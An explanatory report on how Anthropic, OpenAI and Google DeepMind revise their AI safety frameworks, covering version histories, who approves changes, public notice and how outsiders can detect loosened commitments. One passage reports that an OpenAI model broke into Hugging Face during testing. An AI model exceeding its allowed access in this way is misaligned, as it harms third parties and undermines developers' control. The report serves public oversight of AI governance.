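# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind Promised to Revise Their First AI Safety Policies, and Whether Outsiders Could See Commitments Loosen

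## The three policies, their versions and what counts as loosening

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the protections it will require if a model has them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, and each kept the right to rewrite its own. Frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

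The policies cover catastrophes, while other documents cover everyday harms. Anthropic's first RSP (2023) gives as examples of catastrophe thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses nearly the same threshold.

### How an if-then commitment works

The central promise of a framework is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. In version 1.0 of the RSP, for example, Anthropic graded its protections in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It judged that Claude 2, its model at the time, needed only ASL-2. A later model would need the stricter ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe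 compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also need ASL-3 if it reached a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. A capability threshold is a level of ability that, like these, calls for stronger protections.

The "then" half required Anthropic to put security in place for an ASL-3 model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, before training the model. The security had to make theft unlikely to succeed for criminals and other non-state attackers, and significantly expensive for states. Before deploying the model, Anthropic also had to have world-class experts try to get help from it that would significantly enable a catastrophe, and the experts had to fail. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if it could not meet these standards in time.

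A pause is only useful if the warning comes early enough. Anthropic therefore promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts gains from better techniques. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model fell just short of triggering a test, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold before the next one, so it would still be below the dangerous level and Anthropic would have time to pause.

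If a warning came when the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the result. After a false alarm, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. After a genuine warning, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level, updated the policy accordingly and put the security measures in place. The commitment therefore required Anthropic to update the policy before resuming paused training, and the company also reserved a right to revise it.

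### Why the companies kept their policies revisable

Anthropic planned to revise its 2023 policy mainly because nobody had yet built the systems that the higher levels would govern. It expected that any rules it wrote for ASL-4 at that point would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In its public announcement, Anthropic called the commitments "our current best guess" and predicted rapid course corrections.

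OpenAI called its first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document". It said the study of catastrophic AI risk was so young that its risk levels were speculative and would change with further research. The framework tracked four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI described that list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Google DeepMind also presented its 2024 framework as exploratory, and expected it to change significantly as the company learned from using it.

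These reasons rest on a lack of knowledge, and they are fairly strong because some defects in a testing regime show up only in use. By October 2024, for instance, Anthropic had concluded that testing every three months made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, according to the changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Later texts also include other companies' behaviour among the reasons for revision. OpenAI attributed its April 2025 revision partly to faster releases, the growing number of laboratories producing frontier AI, and its own added experience. Anthropic went further in 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

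New knowledge can make a policy stricter or laxer, while fear of being the only company to stop is mostly a reason to promise less. However, Anthropic also pledges in its current policy to make a significant effort to match a rival's clearly better protection where it could do so at similar cost. When a company calls its policy a "living document", it helps to ask which reason it is relying on for the change in question.

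### The versions

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI had replaced its beta once by September 2026, and Google DeepMind had revised its policy twice by the end of 2025. The table covers Anthropic to 2 December 2026, OpenAI to 1 September 2026 and Google DeepMind to the end of 2025. It uses the effective date Anthropic gives each version, and for the other two companies it uses the date of publication or the date on the document.

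| Policy | Version | Date | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broad revision of thresholds, testing and governance |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Thresholds added and split; one commitment replaced |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | One footnote on security |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite |
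| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewording of one threshold; clarifications |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More say over outside review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for one weapons threshold; changes to risk reporting |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Five listed changes, to one threshold and to risk reporting |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
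| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Broad revision with twelve listed changes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Additions on security and on deceptive AI systems |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation; wider treatment of AI systems that resist control |

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still listed version 3.4 there as current. An update to the page does not necessarily mean the policy has changed. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic posted a revised procedure there for employees who report violations.

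OpenAI's list is shorter but easier to misread, because the company has announced a change but not yet published the new text. One of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and there were early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, had crossed the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. In response, OpenAI promised on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to "evolve" the framework, but gave no new wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite involving outside organisations, but OpenAI had said only that it intended to involve them as its approach developed. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and its link to the framework still led to the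 April 2025 revision.

OpenAI (2025) had similarly announced version 2 in advance, saying in a progress report for the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that it was working on a revised framework. It published the new text two months later. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for this document, so the new document does not belong in the list.

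### Loosening, and changes that resemble it

Any version of a framework divides a company's possible conduct into what it must do, what it must not do and what it may decide for itself. A revision loosens the framework when it moves something into the area of free decision. Afterwards the company may do something that its earlier text forbade, or may skip something that its earlier text required. Other changes to the wording have different effects, and Anthropic's changelog has an example of each:

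- Loosening: since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to share its fully unredacted Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees; before, it had to share them with all staff who held regular clearance.
- Tightening, which adds a duty or a prohibition: the same version obliges Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, when it has redacted the public copy of a Risk Report.
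- Clarifying, which alters the words and leaves the duties as they were: in version 3.1 Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require a pause.
- Replacing, which drops one duty and takes on another in its place: in version 2.1 Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections.

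Replacement is the awkward case because the loss of the old duty is always a loosening, and whether the new duty makes up for it is a matter of judgement. Anthropic argued in 2025 that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so a promise organised by level added needless complexity. That argument is reasonable, but the old promise required Anthropic to produce a set of tests, while it can keep a promise to reconsider even if it decides to change nothing. Recording the lost duty and the new one separately is safer than recording only their net effect.

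Clarifications are hard to identify for a different reason. Whether an edit only clarifies a rule depends on what the old wording meant, and the company that wrote the rule also labels the edit. Anthropic says version 3.4 "clarifies" that several outside reviewers may each read a different part of a Risk Report, as long as together they cover all of it. That label is right if the earlier wording already allowed this, but if it required one reviewer to see the whole report, Anthropic loosened the rule. The company's own descriptions of an edit can also differ in emphasis. Anthropic wrote on its web page that neither of the main edits in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it gave the same overall assessment but added that the new wording of one threshold "involves some substantive changes".

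A company can also weaken an if-then commitment without changing the protections themselves. It can raise the level of ability that triggers them, or test for that ability less often. Anthropic tested less often under version 2.0, which lengthened the interval for testing models after training from three months to six.

By contrast, a company does not loosen its policy by using an exception already in the text. Under version 1.0, for example, Anthropic could move a model from ASL-3 back to the lower protections of ASL-2 if society's defences against the danger improved. It could not do so merely because rival language models posed the same danger.

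A change can count as a loosening and still be wise. In its first RSP, Anthropic could imagine needing a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if, for example, a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help in the defence. The longer testing interval was also a loosening, and Anthropic may well be right in its argument for it, that rushing makes tests worse.

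One revision can do several of these things at once. Version 3.4 reduced the required readership of unredacted reports, added a duty to disclose redactions and, by Anthropic's account, clarified the rules on reviewers. It also allowed a Risk Report's coverage to stop up to 30 days before publication. Nobody could infer these changes from the version number, which went only from 3.3 to 3.4. Revisions numbered as small steps have also moved the policy in different directions. Version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders against whom ASL-3 security had to protect, while version 3.2 gave an oversight body new powers.

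Readers therefore have to work out the direction of a change from the texts. The remaining question is whether someone with only public documents could tell that a company had weakened a commitment, and when. For the 200-employee rule they could, since Anthropic's changelog describes the change and dates it to 8 July 2026. This is much less certain where the old wording was vague, or where a company's conduct changes while its policy stays the same.

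## Who had to approve a change

In 2023 Anthropic promised that its board of directors would have to approve every revision of its safety policy. OpenAI gave the decision to its chief executive and let the board reverse it. Google DeepMind made no promise about approval when it published its framework in 2024. None of the three gave anyone outside the company a veto.

### The first procedures

Under version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and then get the board's approval before making a change. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expected most updates to be small, such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests. It did not state who could propose a revision, how much time the trust would get to study it, or whether the board had to answer the trust's objections.

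The tests were part of the policy, so the same procedure covered changes to them. Anthropic needed the board's approval for any new tests it wrote after a false alarm, and an engineering team that wanted to restart a paused run could not make the tests easier on its own.

Anthropic made no exception to board approval for an emergency loosening of its policy. It promised to take such a step only in consultation with governments and to make the case for it public as far as possible.

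OpenAI described a longer procedure in its beta framework. Suppose that staff wanted to raise the level of hacking ability that the company rated as "high" risk. The proposal would have gone through these steps:

1. The Preparedness team, which measured dangerous abilities, or any other team wrote a case for the change. It had to include the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it.
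2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews safety evidence, assessed the case.
3. The SAG's chair sent the case to OpenAI's leadership with reasons and suggested next steps, and shared it with the board.
4. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated, made the final decision.
5. The board could review the decision, reverse it or order a different course.

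Only OpenAI required someone to write down the evidence against a change, which gave its directors more to judge a revision by than the arguments in its favour. But OpenAI also said that its leadership could make decisions without the SAG, so that the group could not "filibuster". The leadership could therefore change the framework without hearing from the group at all. OpenAI did not limit this exception to emergencies, when preventing delay is a reasonable aim, and it already had a fast track for urgent risks.

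Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) promised that the company would review the framework periodically and publish substantive revisions "as appropriate", but it did not name anyone who had to propose, review or approve them. The company was exploring how to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached a testing threshold, and how to involve independent third parties in assessing risks, but neither plan concerned changes to the framework itself.

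Someone at Google presumably approved revisions anyway, but the company could change who approved them, or skip approval, without breaking any published commitment.

### Consultation and consent

A company that must consult a body has to hear its opinion before acting but can then go ahead even if the body objects, whereas a company that needs the body's consent cannot. The difference matters only for contested changes, which are the ones an outsider would worry about most.

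Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to consult the trustees about a change, but it needed only the board's approval to make it. If managers had wanted to test models half as often and the trustees had thought this reckless, Anthropic could have heard their objections, obtained the board's approval the next day and still kept its promise.

OpenAI's board could undo a change but did not have to approve one. If directors do nothing, perhaps because they are busy, divided or badly informed, a change at OpenAI stands, while a change at Anthropic fails for lack of approval.

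Even people who follow these policies closely can mix up the terms. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical article from May 2025, called for Anthropic to flag more clearly "any change significant enough to require LTBT approval", but no change to the policy requires the trust's approval.

Anthropic distinguishes between consultation and approval. In version 3.4, it promises to "consult with the Board and obtain the approval of the LTBT" when choosing outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. For changes to the policy, the board approves and the trust advises. The weaker wording for the trust's role in policy changes is therefore probably deliberate.

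Consultation still has some value because the company must explain a change to people who do not work for it, and they may spot a mistake. The trustees can also respond to a bad decision by electing different directors later, though how much that threat matters depends on how many seats they fill. OpenAI's SAG was in a weaker position because the company's leadership chose its members and could bypass it.

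### How the approval rules changed

Anthropic introduced new internal governance procedures with version 2.0 in October 2024. Under version 2.1, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Version 3.4 has the same rule.

Naming the two proposers makes them answerable for each revision. It also lets these two people, who run the policy day to day, decide which changes reach the board. The wording on timing is slightly looser too. In 2023 the board's approval had to follow the consultation, while "in consultation with" makes the order less clear.

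A bigger change in 2024 concerned what the board had to approve. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a case that each model was far enough below the capability thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would judge the case. Anthropic argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

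The practical argument is good, because a board would struggle to keep up with frequent changes in test design. But the board had to approve only changes to the policy itself, so once the tests were outside it, Anthropic could make them easier without asking the board. Anthropic also sets out its goals for reducing risk in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced in 2026. It shares the roadmap with the board and the trust, but the policy does not require either to approve changes to it.

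The approval rule in version 2.1 also no longer included the promise to consult governments before loosening the policy in an emergency. A footnote to that rule covered a different emergency. Anthropic could lower its protections if a rival was reaching a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate, but it would not have to consult any government first. The approval rule in version 3.4 contains neither provision.

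The trust, meanwhile, gained powers over other matters. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 also requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with its models largely because they add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

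These are real vetoes, and the second applies where a company under competitive pressure is most likely to rationalize taking a risk. But they exist only in the policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trust. The board could therefore remove the vetoes against the trust's wishes.

OpenAI kept the basic order of its procedure in version 2 (April 2025). The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The leadership can still decide without the SAG. OpenAI added a requirement to review the framework at least once a year. It also made the SAG responsible for approving threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the capability thresholds.

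The new description of the procedure omits several of the beta's safeguards. OpenAI no longer requires a written case with the evidence for and against a change, and no longer promises to send one to the board or to give the directors the documents they need without being asked. It also dropped the duty to consult the board about who sits on the SAG.

OpenAI may still do all of this in practice, but it no longer has to, so each omission loosens its commitments. OpenAI listed none of these omissions in its changelog, where it described the revision of its governance process as a clarification.

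Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) was the company's first version to name internal councils, but it gave none of them a stated role in changing the framework. It required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the company's response when a test indicated that a model might soon reach a dangerous level of ability. The company gave three examples of these bodies: its own AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also check periodically how the company was carrying out the framework.

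That gap had partly closed by version 3.1, which Google DeepMind published on 17 April 2026 and still listed as the newest version on its *Frontier Safety* page in July. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company reviews the framework at least once a year, and must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that its own compliance has seriously declined. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the new version and the assessment behind it.

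Review is a weaker check than approval. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it will release a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds only after a governance body "determines the residual risk to be acceptable". It does not require a governance body's approval for a new version of the framework.

The framework also no longer names the councils. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the revision an improvement overall but called its new governance section "thin". According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council includes senior managers of Google and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Either could be one of the "appropriate" bodies for a change to the framework, but version 3.1 does not specify which bodies those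 are.

The table compares the first version of each policy with the latest version discussed here. "Leadership" at OpenAI means the chief executive or someone they designate.

| Policy and version | Who proposes | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto | Who appoints the advisers | Part for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Not stated | LTBT | Board | Board, by withholding approval | Trustees, under the 2023 arrangement | LTBT gives advice; governments too in an emergency |
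| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | LTBT | Board | Board, by withholding approval | Not stated in the policy | LTBT gives advice |
| OpenAI beta (2023) | Any team | SAG | Leadership | Board, by reversing the decision | Leadership, after consulting the board | None |
| OpenAI 2 (2025) | Not stated | SAG | Leadership | Board, by reversing the decision | Leadership | None |
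| Google DeepMind 1.0 (2024) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | Not stated | Unnamed governance bodies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |

OpenAI has promised to change its framework and intends to involve outside organisations, but version 2 gives them no formal role in approving the changes.

### How independent the approvers were

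Under the arrangement that Anthropic announced in September 2023, its trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors, so they did not depend on the chief executive or other managers for another term. The trust was not completely independent, however, because a supermajority of investors could amend the arrangement.

At OpenAI, members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had to approve a change. OpenAI describes the group as made up of its own leaders, and the chief executive or a designee appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the leadership may reappoint them, so someone who opposed a revision that the chief executive wanted could be off the group within a year. The group's advice still has value, since its members know the models well and may argue frankly in private, but outsiders should not treat its agreement as an independent check.

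Anthropic's board has the deciding vote, so the trust's advice would carry much more weight if trustees had chosen most of the directors. According to Obsolete, TIME cited Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents in reporting in May 2024 that the trust would choose three of the five directors by that November. In May 2025 Anthropic's website listed four directors. Obsolete concluded that the trust appeared to have fallen short, and Anthropic had not answered its question about this when the article appeared.

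A list of four directors shows that the board had an empty seat, but not how many of the four the trust had chosen or who was responsible for the delay. The trust may have had the right to fill more seats and not yet used it, which would be a different failing from the company keeping the trust out.

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 took effect in March and May 2025, after the date by which the trust was supposed to have its majority. If Obsolete was right about the shortfall, directors the trust had not chosen still held at least half the votes on both versions.

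Board membership changes, so the May 2025 count cannot show who had elected each director when the board voted on the five versions that Anthropic issued in 2026. Judging those revisions requires that information. Even if the trust had elected a majority, consulting it would not be the same as getting its consent, because the directors it elects can still disagree with it.

When Obsolete asked Anthropic what a commitment meant if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny, a spokesperson rejected the idea that the policy "can be updated at any time" and pointed to the approval rule. The rule does stop a single manager from rewriting the policy. But it requires the agreement of only two senior managers and the board, and it sets no minimum period between a proposal and a vote, so it does much less to prevent a change that the whole leadership wants.

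At OpenAI, the corresponding check is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Version 2 gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports. The full board holds the power to reverse a decision, so a committee with concerns would still have to persuade the other directors.

OpenAI wrote this rule in April 2025, before it restructured later that year, and the framework sets no requirements for who may sit on the committee. Outsiders who want to judge the committee's independence after the restructuring therefore have to examine its members and the company's new governing documents. They cannot make the same assessment of Google DeepMind until the company identifies the bodies that review its revisions.

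### Records of the deliberation

All three companies have published descriptions of what they changed, and Anthropic and OpenAI have usually given reasons. But their policies and changelogs do not include minutes, vote counts or the advice that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Google DeepMind's councils gave. Readers therefore cannot tell from these documents whether anyone argued against a change.

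Anthropic came closest in July 2026, when it revised its threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. In the changelog for version 3.4, it addressed a question that had "come up in discussion": would AI tools cross the threshold if they sped up research dramatically, but overall progress stayed constant or slowed because other sources of progress were weakening? Anthropic decided that they would not, and explained why. Readers can learn from the entry what the doubt or disagreement was about, but Anthropic didn't say who raised it or what the trustees thought.

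OpenAI should have a fuller internal record of the revision than it published. The beta's rules, which were in force while OpenAI prepared version 2, required a written case for any change, including the evidence against it. OpenAI also had to document its reports and decisions and make them visible to the board and, with some redactions, to staff. It did not promise to publish any of this. With version 2, it published four reasons for revising the framework and a list of the main changes.

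About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could ask for proof that the board voted on a revision and that the trust was consulted beforehand. The review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so the reviewer would not have to judge whether the board was right to approve the change. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings.

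## What the public was promised about notice and records

Outsiders cannot see how a board voted on a revision, so they depend on the text a company publishes and its record of changes. Only Anthropic promised in its first policy to put every change into the public document before acting on it.

### The notice clauses side by side

| Policy and version | When the public gets the new text | Record of changes | Old versions |
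|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Before Anthropic implements the change | Changes "noted" in the document | No promise |
| Anthropic 2.1 (2025) | Before the change takes effect | Differences listed in a changelog | No promise |
| Anthropic 3.0 and 3.4 (2026) | On or before the effective date | Differences listed in a changelog | Promise covers only the current version |
| OpenAI beta (2023) | No promise | Visible to the board and staff | No promise |
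| OpenAI 2 (2025) | No promise | Has a changelog, but no promise of future entries | No promise |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (2024) | "As appropriate", for substantive revisions | No promise | No promise |

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that updates would be "noted and reflected in this document before they are implemented", so it could not start testing less often and update the document a week later. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to update the public text before changes took effect and to record "any differences" in a changelog. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has been free to publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

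That last change is a loosening, though the public loses less than a day of notice. The changelog entry for version 3.0 does not list it. Anthropic wrote only two sentences there, one describing the version as a comprehensive rewrite and one linking to a summary on its website.

OpenAI's beta framework gave the public no right to see what the board and staff could see, and the procedure for changing version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public. OpenAI published version 2 with a changelog, and in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to keep publishing test findings with each frontier model release. It also said it expected to keep updating the framework, but this forecast gave the public no right to be notified of changes.

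Google DeepMind's promise lets the company decide whether a revision is substantive and whether publishing it is appropriate. The company has published several versions, but outsiders could not tell if it had also adopted an unpublished one.

### What "before" is worth without a minimum period

A promise to publish policy changes before they take effect can stop a company from working to private rules while the public reads older, stricter ones. Publishing even a minute ahead is enough for that. A longer interval can also give outsiders time to object before the change takes effect.

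None of the clauses in the table sets a minimum notice period, so a company bound only by its policy could publish a change and apply it the same day. Some laws now impose their own deadlines.

Anthropic seems to have done roughly that every time. It announced version 2.0 in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) on 15 October 2024, the day the version took effect. GovAI dates the release of version 3.0 to 24 February 2026, also its effective date. Anthropic's policy page lists versions 2.1, 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 under the dates they took effect, but this is weaker evidence, because Anthropic may use the effective date as a heading whatever day it posts the text. The date for version 3.3 has some support, because Anthropic last updated that copy of the page on 26 May 2026, the day the version took effect.

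Anthropic issued versions 2.0 and 3.0 while its own rules still required it to publish "before" the change. Publishing on the same day meets that requirement only if the new text takes effect later that day, and nobody can check this when the effective date doesn't include a time. The 2026 wording therefore matched the promise to what Anthropic was already doing.

For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the gap cannot be calculated because the available dates show when they published or last edited a version, not when it took effect. The cover of OpenAI's version 2, for example, gives only a "last updated" date of 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced revisions in advance in February 2025 and August 2026 but did not give the wording, so outsiders could lobby for what they wanted in the new text but had no specific change to object to.

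Even a strict notice clause works only if the company recognises that it is changing the policy. In version 1.0, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, and said they would almost certainly change. It later ran different tasks without first updating the document. Anthropic disclosed this in October 2024, when it published version 2.0, and conceded that the old policy could be read as requiring an update. It argued that the new tasks made a stronger test, which may well be true, but the public learned of the change only after Anthropic had relied on the new tasks.

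In a footnote to version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic said that where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, it would first follow the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, then aim to clarify the public wording in the next update.

### Whether anyone asked for comments

Anthropic and OpenAI both took advice from outsiders they chose. Anthropic thanked "many external groups" in version 2.1 for guidance on developing and refining the policy, and OpenAI thanked external researchers and industry peers for contributing to its version 2. Neither company published a draft for public comment, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework did not provide for public comment either.

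Anthropic invited comments on policies already in force. Version 1.0 welcomed input from other groups working on AI risk, and version 2.1 gave an email address for suggestions. Version 3.4 contains neither the address nor the general invitation.

Readers' comments have nevertheless changed the text. In version 3.0, Anthropic set one threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. According to Anthropic, it could have meant doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, which took effect 37 days after version 3.0.

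If Anthropic had published version 3.0 as a draft for those 37 days, it could have fixed the sentence before anyone had to apply it. A comment period probably would not have settled the threshold permanently, though, because Anthropic revised it again in July.

A fixed notice period would delay stricter rules as well as laxer ones, and publishing a draft threshold might reveal what an unreleased model can do. A company could avoid delaying stricter rules by applying the notice period only to changes that relax a duty. It would then have to identify those changes publicly, which would also be useful to outsiders.

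### The tools of record

Once a change is in force, an outsider has to reconstruct it from whatever record the company kept. Five tools help with this:

- **Version number.** It tells readers that the text has changed, though not how far or in which direction, and it cannot expose an edit that a company makes without changing the number.
- **Effective date.** It shows which rules governed a decision on a given day. Anthropic's version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, for instance, so version 2.1 applied to anything the company decided on 10 May. A "last updated" date shows only when someone last edited the words.
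- **Changelog.** It can explain why the company made a change, which no comparison of texts can do. But the company chooses what to include and how to describe it.
- **Redline.** It marks every insertion and deletion, including those the company thought too small to mention. It gives no reasons, and it can make a paragraph that has only moved look like one deletion and one addition.
- **Archive of old versions.** It lets anyone make a redline that the company did not provide. If the company runs the archive, readers have to trust that it has not replaced a file.

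Anthropic's eight revisions differ considerably in the notice and records they offer. In the table, "by page date" marks gaps based only on the dates in the policy page's headings. The redline column is based on that page as of 26 May 2026, or as of 2 December for version 3.4.

| Version | Effective date | Days from publication to effect | Changelog entry | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 0 | Eleven "most notable changes" | No |
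| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 0 (by page date) | Two "key changes" | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 0 (by page date) | One change, with reasons | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 0 | Two sentences, including a link | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 0 (by page date) | Three changes, plus minor edits | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 0 (by page date) | Three changes | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 0 | Two changes, plus minor terminology edits | Yes |
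| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Not established | Five changes, plus minor corrections | Yes |

Anthropic supplied a redline for version 2.2, which amended a single footnote, but not for its largest revisions, the broad revision of 2024 and the rewrite of 2026. It had a reasonable excuse for the rewrite, since a redline of a document rewritten from scratch marks almost everything and helps very little. It had less excuse for omitting one for version 2.1, which it described on its page as "minor updates", because that redline would have been short and easy to read.

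The changelog also has gaps. Anthropic promised in version 2.1 to record "any differences", but it introduced its list for that version with "The key changes include", so a reader cannot tell from the list whether anything is missing. In April 2026, Anthropic promised on its page to log all further changes both there and in the policy. The entries for versions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 still end with a general phrase for minor edits, but readers can use the redline for those versions to check what the phrase covers.

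Anthropic added another record in 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, arranged by subject. Readers can use it to follow one threshold across several versions, but only after the changes have taken effect.

### What the companies keep, and what they promise to keep

In May 2026, all eight versions of the policy that Anthropic had issued were available on its policy page. But in the policy, Anthropic promises only to keep the current version on its website, so it could remove the other seven without breaking that promise.

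Anthropic made a stronger promise about a less binding document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it says are not hard commitments. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep past roadmaps available. A separate page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, preserves the old wording of individual goals. One goal was to build an internal method that found ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. The page gives the goal's wording as of 19 February 2026, its target date (1 January 2027), and the dates it was completed (6 October 2026) and removed from the roadmap by Anthropic (19 October).

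A reader of that page can follow a promise from beginning to end without comparing two documents. Anthropic could keep the same kind of record for the commitments in the policy itself, where an unannounced deletion would matter more.

Outside archives can help preserve a policy's text if a company removes or replaces the file. AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI laws and policies, holds a plain-text copy of OpenAI's (2023) beta framework. The Observatory warns that this copy is unofficial and may omit footnotes and tables, so someone comparing texts could mistake a missing footnote for a deleted commitment.

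Anthropic's notice clause also covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy, although some of the detail is in companion documents. One of these sets out how employees can report violations of the policy and how Anthropic protects them from retaliation. Anthropic released a new version internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March, between 24 and 51 days later, depending on the day of the internal release.

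Anthropic said the new version added reporting channels, gave employees an informal way to ask about possible violations and aligned the document with version 3.0. Those changes appear to help employees, and Anthropic was open about the delay. But the notice clause would also have allowed it to remove a reporting channel and tell the public a month later.

### How to compare two versions

Because the companies' own records are incomplete, the accounts of individual revisions that follow use a comparison of the texts, in four steps:

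1. List the commitments in the old version one at a time, noting who must do what, by when and with which exceptions. Leave out hopes and forecasts.
2. Find what happened to each commitment in the next version. The company may have kept it, tightened it, clarified it, replaced it, weakened it or dropped it. Search by meaning as well as by wording, since a duty may have moved to another section under a new name.
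3. Look for each loosening in the company's public notice, meaning its announcement or the entry on its policy page, and then in the changelog.
4. Set the effective date against the date of the company's next model release, to see whether the old commitment would soon have constrained it.

The third step classifies the changes. A change is announced if the company stated it in the public notice, logged if the company stated it only in the changelog, and unlogged if a reader can find it only by comparing the texts. A change counts as announced or logged only if the statement is specific enough for a reader to learn what the company no longer has to do. "New procedures related to internal governance", a phrase from the entry for version 2.0, would not be enough to log the loss of a particular duty.

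In version 1.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". It replaced this promise about next-level tests in version 2.1.

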